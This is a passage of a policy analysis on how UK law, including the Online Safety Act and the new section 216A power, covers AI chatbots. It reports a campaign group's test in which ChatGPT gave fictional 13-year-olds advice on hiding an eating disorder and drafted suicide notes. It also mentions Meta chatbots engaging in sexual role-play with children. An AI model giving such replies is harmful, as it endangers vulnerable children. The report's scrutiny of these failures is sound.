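Ofcom had already penalised a "nudification" site, which uses AI to make people in photographs appear naked. Katten reported that the penalties were among Ofcom's first six fines under the Act. They were for inadequate age checks, not for making the images, and Ofcom added £5,000 because the company had failed to comply with an information request.

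Ofcom still listed the Novi investigation as open in June 2026, and does not appear to have published a decision since.

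## The dispute over unclear coverage and Parliament's response

Charities and peers have criticised Ofcom for not saying clearly which chatbots the Act covers. They have also complained that the Act leaves too many out. Ofcom could make the coverage clearer by publishing more, but it has no power to widen the Act.

### The complaint that Ofcom was unclear

In April 2025 Andy Burrows of the Molly Rose Foundation called Ofcom's response to the risks of chatbots "muddled and confused", according to The Independent's *Regulation of AI chatbots is 'muddled and confused', charity warns*. The Wall Street Journal had just reported that Meta's chatbots would take part in sexual role-play with users, including children. Meta called the newspaper's testing manipulative and unrepresentative, but changed its products. Burrows said Ofcom had "repeatedly declined to state" whether chatbots could trigger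 the Act's illegal content duties. If the Act had loopholes, he wanted Ofcom to stop "dodging the question" and explain how to close them.

Ofcom's Mark Bunting told the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the Act treats AI-generated content like any other content if it is illegal or harmful to children. But he accepted that the legal position on some of the technology was "not entirely clear". Ofcom thought the Act covered chatbots and character services in some circumstances, but probably did not cover "the mere fact of chatting with a chatbot".

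Burrows was only partly right, because Ofcom had already gone some way towards answering his question by stating in its November 2024 letter that the Act covers some chatbots. But Ofcom had not set out in writing which chatbots the Act does not cover, and Bunting could only say "probably" about the most ordinary way of using one.

The uncertainty lasted for the rest of the year. In July, the *Me Myself AI Report* (2025) by Internet Matters, a charity that advises families on online safety, described the Act's application to chatbots as unclear. In a Lords debate late in 2025, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, Baroness Boycott said some companies argued that generative AI was a search service and therefore covered, while others disagreed. Baroness Owen asked in the same debate how "we can have been in a state of ambiguity for so long".

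Ofcom answered most of this complaint with its December 2025 explainer and February 2026 statement. A company could now use three conditions to check whether its product was outside the Act. A parent would find this harder, because Ofcom still did not say which well-known assistants it regarded as search services. It named ChatGPT's search function only in July 2026. In its *AI Chatbots Policy Briefing*, the suicide prevention charity Samaritans asked the government to publish "urgently" which chatbot models the Act covers.

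### The complaint that the Act leaves chatbots out

When Ofcom clarified its position, it confirmed campaigners' fear that some one-to-one chatbots are outside the Act altogether, and it did not argue that excluding them was sensible. It said that it can act only on harms the Act covers, as RPC noted, and that any wider powers were a matter for government and Parliament. Bunting had taken a similar position in April 2025, when he offered to help government and Parliament build on the existing law.

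Campaigners drew some of their evidence from a test of ChatGPT by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* describes how researchers set up three accounts for fictional 13-year-olds in the United States. "Bridget" was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, "Sophie" was fixated on losing weight, and "Brad" wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. The researchers used each account to talk to ChatGPT for up to two hours, with 20 prompts on that account's theme.

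ChatGPT often warned the supposed teenagers about risky behaviour but then gave them detailed, personalised advice on it, including how to hide an eating disorder. It also drafted suicide notes. The researchers repeated the test on a larger scale and classed more than half of 1,200 responses as dangerous, according to The Independent.

The test is good evidence that ChatGPT's safeguards could fail with a child who kept asking. It does not show how often real teenagers receive such replies, because the researchers chose prompts to test the guardrails and OpenAI has since released several newer models. If the child were in the UK, Part 3 of the Act would apply only to the replies that counted as search content, because nobody shared any of them with another user.

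Baroness Berger raised the findings in the Lords on 4 November 2025, saying ChatGPT had advised a 13-year-old on self-harm within two minutes. The minister had just told peers that the Act places "robust duties on all in-scope services", including those that deploy chatbots (Parallel Parliament, 2025). That was accurate, but it did not address chatbots or replies outside the Act's scope.

The number of chatbots the Act leaves out is less clear. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, argues that the Act's categories "do not easily apply to the core functionality of chatbots". It also points out that the Act covers many chatbots anyway. Grok and Meta's chatbots are part of social networks or messaging services, and ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity can search the web. The services the Act leaves out entirely are therefore probably companion chatbots and other apps that rely on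 a model alone. For the big assistants, the gap is in the replies they write without searching the web.

### Ofcom's research on companionship

Ofcom's figures of 24 November 2026 come from a survey of 2,004 UK children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). Of the children who use the internet, 81 per cent had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Among those users, 53 per cent had used one for schoolwork and 9 per cent for company or someone to talk to. The second group makes up about 7 per cent of all the online children surveyed.

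The news site bdnews24.com (2026) gives more of the results in a Bengali report. About 35 per cent of the child users talked to a chatbot every day, and just over a third of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had role-played with one. Ofcom also surveyed 2,081 adults in Great Britain, of whom 64 per cent had recently used a chatbot. In the adult results, 12 per cent reported talking to AI characters and 8 per cent using chatbots for mental health.

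In May, Ofcom (2026) had reported that 56 per cent of children aged 8 to 17 used AI and that 11 per cent had used it as someone to talk to or "as a friend". The November survey used different questions, so the two sets of figures do not show a trend. Use for companionship may not have fallen, and overall use may not have risen as fast as the figures suggest. The November survey also relied on what children said they did and did not establish whether it harmed them.

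Children of the Digital Age gives the example of a pupil who opens a chatbot for help with maths and ends up asking why a friend has stopped speaking to them. Rules that applied only to apps marketed as companions would not cover that conversation.

Ofcom describes *Artificial Intimacy*, the discussion paper that accompanied the survey, as research on how people use AI companions and what this "could mean for online safety". The paper considers risks beyond individual harmful messages. A chatbot that is always attentive and remembers earlier conversations might make a child dependent on it without ever writing anything prohibited.

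The Act is poorly suited to that risk because a long series of individually harmless replies would be hard to classify as illegal content or content harmful to children. Extending the present duties to every companion app would therefore address only some of Ofcom's concerns.

### The government's promise and the Kidron amendments

Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer who campaigns on children's online safety, tried to change the law through the Crime and Policing Bill. In the Lords debate in late 2025, supporters of her amendment 479 said it would settle the confusion over whether generative AI is a search service, and that amendment 480 would stop chatbots producing illegal or harmful content for children.

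In February 2026, after the Grok scandal, the government promised to "move fast to shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers comply with the Act's illegal content duties, according to Yan (2026), in *UK Seeks More Powers Under Online Safety Act to Tackle AI Harms*. PC Gamer's *'No platform gets a free pass'* reported that the government also wanted powers in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Bill to "act at speed". Samaritans welcomed the announcement as a positive first step.

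In March the government proposed adding to the Crime and Policing Bill a power for ministers to amend the Online Safety Act. The Lords went further on 18 March, approving amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, as RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) describes. For adult users, the offence covered content promoting terrorism, violence or threats to national security or public safety. For users under 18, it also covered content harmful to children, such as pornography and encouragement of suicide or eating disorders. Companies would have had to assess and address the risks before releasing a chatbot in the UK, and offenders could have faced up to five years in prison.

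Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* records that the minister Sarah Jones opposed Kidron's amendments in the Commons on 14 April. She argued that regulation would work better than criminal law and would reach companies abroad. She also said the government's power was broader in some respects, because it could cover image generators and chatbot toys that Kidron's amendments would miss. She instead offered a progress report to Parliament by the end of the year.

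Dame Caroline Dinenage, a Conservative MP, thought the government's approach was "too narrow" because it concentrated on taking down illegal content. She wanted companies to design chatbots to prevent harm, including harm from addictive or manipulative features, and compared the government's plan to waiting for an aircraft to crash before considering its safety. Jones agreed that companies should design out such problems, but said the hard part was how to do it.

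#### Whether the offence survived

Law firms have given conflicting accounts of what happened next. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* told clients that the Act as passed makes it an offence to supply a chatbot that produces proscribed content. In June, RPC still described the Lords amendments as a proposal on its way to the Commons, although the bill had become law on 29 April.

The statute does not support either account. Wiggin lists the offence with the new ministerial power and the rule on companies' liability for crimes by senior managers, both of which are in Part 17 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Section 248 contains the power, section 249 requires the progress report that Jones had offered, and section 250 deals with senior managers. No section in that Part creates an offence of supplying a chatbot. Parliament appears to have accepted the report instead of the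 offence.

The Act creates some narrower offences that could apply to a chatbot company. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties* (2026) lists offences of making or supplying tools that generate child sexual abuse images or fake intimate images. These offences are aimed at specialised models and "nudification" tools, not at a general chatbot that gives a child dangerous advice.

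### What section 216A allows

Section 248 inserted section 216A into the Online Safety Act, and it has been in force since 29 April 2026. It allows the Secretary of State to amend the Act by regulations. The amendments must aim to reduce the risk of harm to people in the UK from illegal AI-generated content or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate priority offences.

An AI service is any internet service that can produce AI-generated content, even if only part of the service can do so and most of its content comes from elsewhere. The definition applies whether or not the service lets users share content or search. It would include a private companion chatbot and a photo editor with one AI feature. The section does not define "AI-generated", leaving that to the regulations.

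Under section 216A, regulations may:

- apply the Part 3 duties on illegal content to AI services, or create similar ones, including duties on risk assessment, user reports and complaints;
- require providers to report AI-generated child sexual abuse material and act against fraudulent advertisements;
- give Ofcom powers over these providers to demand information, charge fees, issue codes and impose fines;
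- exempt some kinds of AI service or treat different kinds differently;
- cover services based abroad, as long as they meet tests for a link with the UK like those for existing services.

The section also deals with two of the difficulties with single outputs. It sets aside the rule that illegal content on a user-to-user service must be user-generated, so regulations can cover a reply that only one person sees. Ministers can also amend any provision that mentions a bot or an automated tool, including section 59(12). They could use this power to decide whose intention counts when a chatbot encourages suicide. If they don't, new duties might still not cover many of the replies that prompted the change.

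The gap in coverage of standalone Grok would be easier to close. Osborne Clarke says that creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or asking for one, will become a priority offence. Regulations could then require xAI to take measures against people using Grok to do this, even if they never post the result.

None of these duties exists yet. Jones told MPs that chatbots such as Grok "will have to proactively remove" illegal images, but section 216A does not itself require them to do anything. The government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2026) calls it "a discretionary power" and says that ministers will make regulations after consultation if the evidence supports them. This commitment is weaker than the February promise to force all chatbot providers to comply.

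Section 249 requires ministers to report to Parliament by 31 December 2026 on their progress towards making regulations, unless they lay draft regulations before then. The deadline had not passed in early December. The section sets no date for making the regulations, so a report of slow progress would still satisfy it.

### Legal content that harms children

Section 216A refers only to the illegal content duties, so it does not let ministers impose duties over legal content simply because it is harmful to children. Much of what ChatGPT told the imaginary teenagers was probably harmful but legal. Advice on extreme dieting, for example, is not usually a crime, though the child safety duties in Part 3 cover it.

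Lorna Woods, a law professor who advises the Online Safety Act Network, told Yan that the choice of bill caused part of this problem. A rule about chatbots had to relate to illegal activity to fit within the Crime and Policing Bill, but concerns about chatbots also include mental health and addiction. She called the result "a partial solution".

The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, which became law on the same day, could cover some of the rest. It lets ministers require specified internet services to block children or restrict their access to particular features. The law firm Stephenson Harwood, in *AI chatbots facing tighter rules under new laws*, also thinks it may cover wider risks to children. Ministers could, for instance, set a minimum age for companion apps or bar children from role-play, without having to show that any reply was illegal.

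The government's consultation on how to use these powers, which closed on 26 May, covered chatbots. According to Osborne Clarke, the government asked about minimum ages, time limits and feature restrictions for children who use chatbots. But the powers concern children's access to a service, so they are less suited to improving the answers a chatbot gives a 15-year-old, and they do not help vulnerable adults.

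Here ministers must eventually make regulations. They had three months from 29 April to publish a progress statement with a timetable. The first regulations are due within 12 months of that statement, and if ministers miss this deadline they must explain why and lay the regulations within another six months, according to Mondaq's *Online safety regime extended by Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act*. If they published the statement at the end of July 2026, the final deadline for the first regulations would be around January 2028. The government has said it intends to move faster. The timetable does not guarantee that the first regulations will deal with chatbots, and much of the pressure has been for a ban on social media.

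### Objections to changing the Act by regulation

Section 216A gives ministers a wide "Henry VIII power", the legal term for a power to rewrite an Act of Parliament. It is wide because it lets them amend "any provision" of the Online Safety Act except its definition of harm, and because the lists of what regulations may include are not exhaustive. Woods told Yan that the new powers in the two bills amounted to "basically" a third of the Online Safety Act. Members of Parliament can approve or reject the regulations but cannot amend them.

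Critics doubt that the time saved is worth it. Javier Ruiz Diaz of Amnesty International UK said that shortcuts leave "holes for companies to exploit". Other critics worried that technology companies would find it easier to lobby a few ministers than hundreds of MPs. Owen Bennett, a former head of international online safety at Ofcom, was more concerned about trust. He thought the Act, which has been controversial, would survive only if the government could say that it had public backing.

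In its memorandum, the government defended the power by arguing that chatbots change quickly and that it could not wait for another suitable bill. It also said it lacked the evidence to write detailed duties into this one. It acknowledged the "Henry VIII nature" of the power, but argued that its purposes limit it and that most of the new duties would resemble existing ones. Both Houses must approve a draft before the regulations can take effect, which the government said would give Parliament a chance to debate them.

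Some of the academics Yan interviewed partly agreed. Elena Abrusci of Brunel University called the remaining parliamentary supervision "extremely limited", but noted that ministers could already add offences to the Act by regulation. Elena Martellozzo of Middlesex University said the powers were not "a blank cheque" because they were tied to specific harms.

The government has a good case for leaving technical details, such as which small services to exempt, to regulations. Its case is weaker for leaving the basic question of whether to regulate private conversations with a chatbot. Ofcom had made the gap clear by December 2025, and Parliament could have decided that question in the bill and left the details for later. Using regulations also carries a legal risk, because a court can quash regulations that go beyond the power Parliament gave but cannot quash an Act. A chatbot company could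 therefore challenge the new duties in a way it could not if Parliament had written them itself.
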